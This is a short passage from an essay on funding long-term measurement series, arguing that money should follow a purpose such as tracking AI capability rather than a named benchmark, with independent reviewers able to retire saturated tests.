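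Guaranteed funding could also prolong a useless measure. Permanent support for the Scandinavian carbon dioxide network would have paid for decades of readings too noisy to show the trend, and an endowment tied to an AI test from 2023 would now be funding a test on which models score almost perfectly. Funders should therefore commit money to a purpose, such as tracking how much work AI can do without help, instead of to a named test. Outside reviewers could decide every few years whether the series still served that purpose. They would need the power to close it and enough money to run it alongside its replacement before it ended. They should not judge it by how exciting its recent results were, because a flat line might be the first good evidence that progress had slowed.
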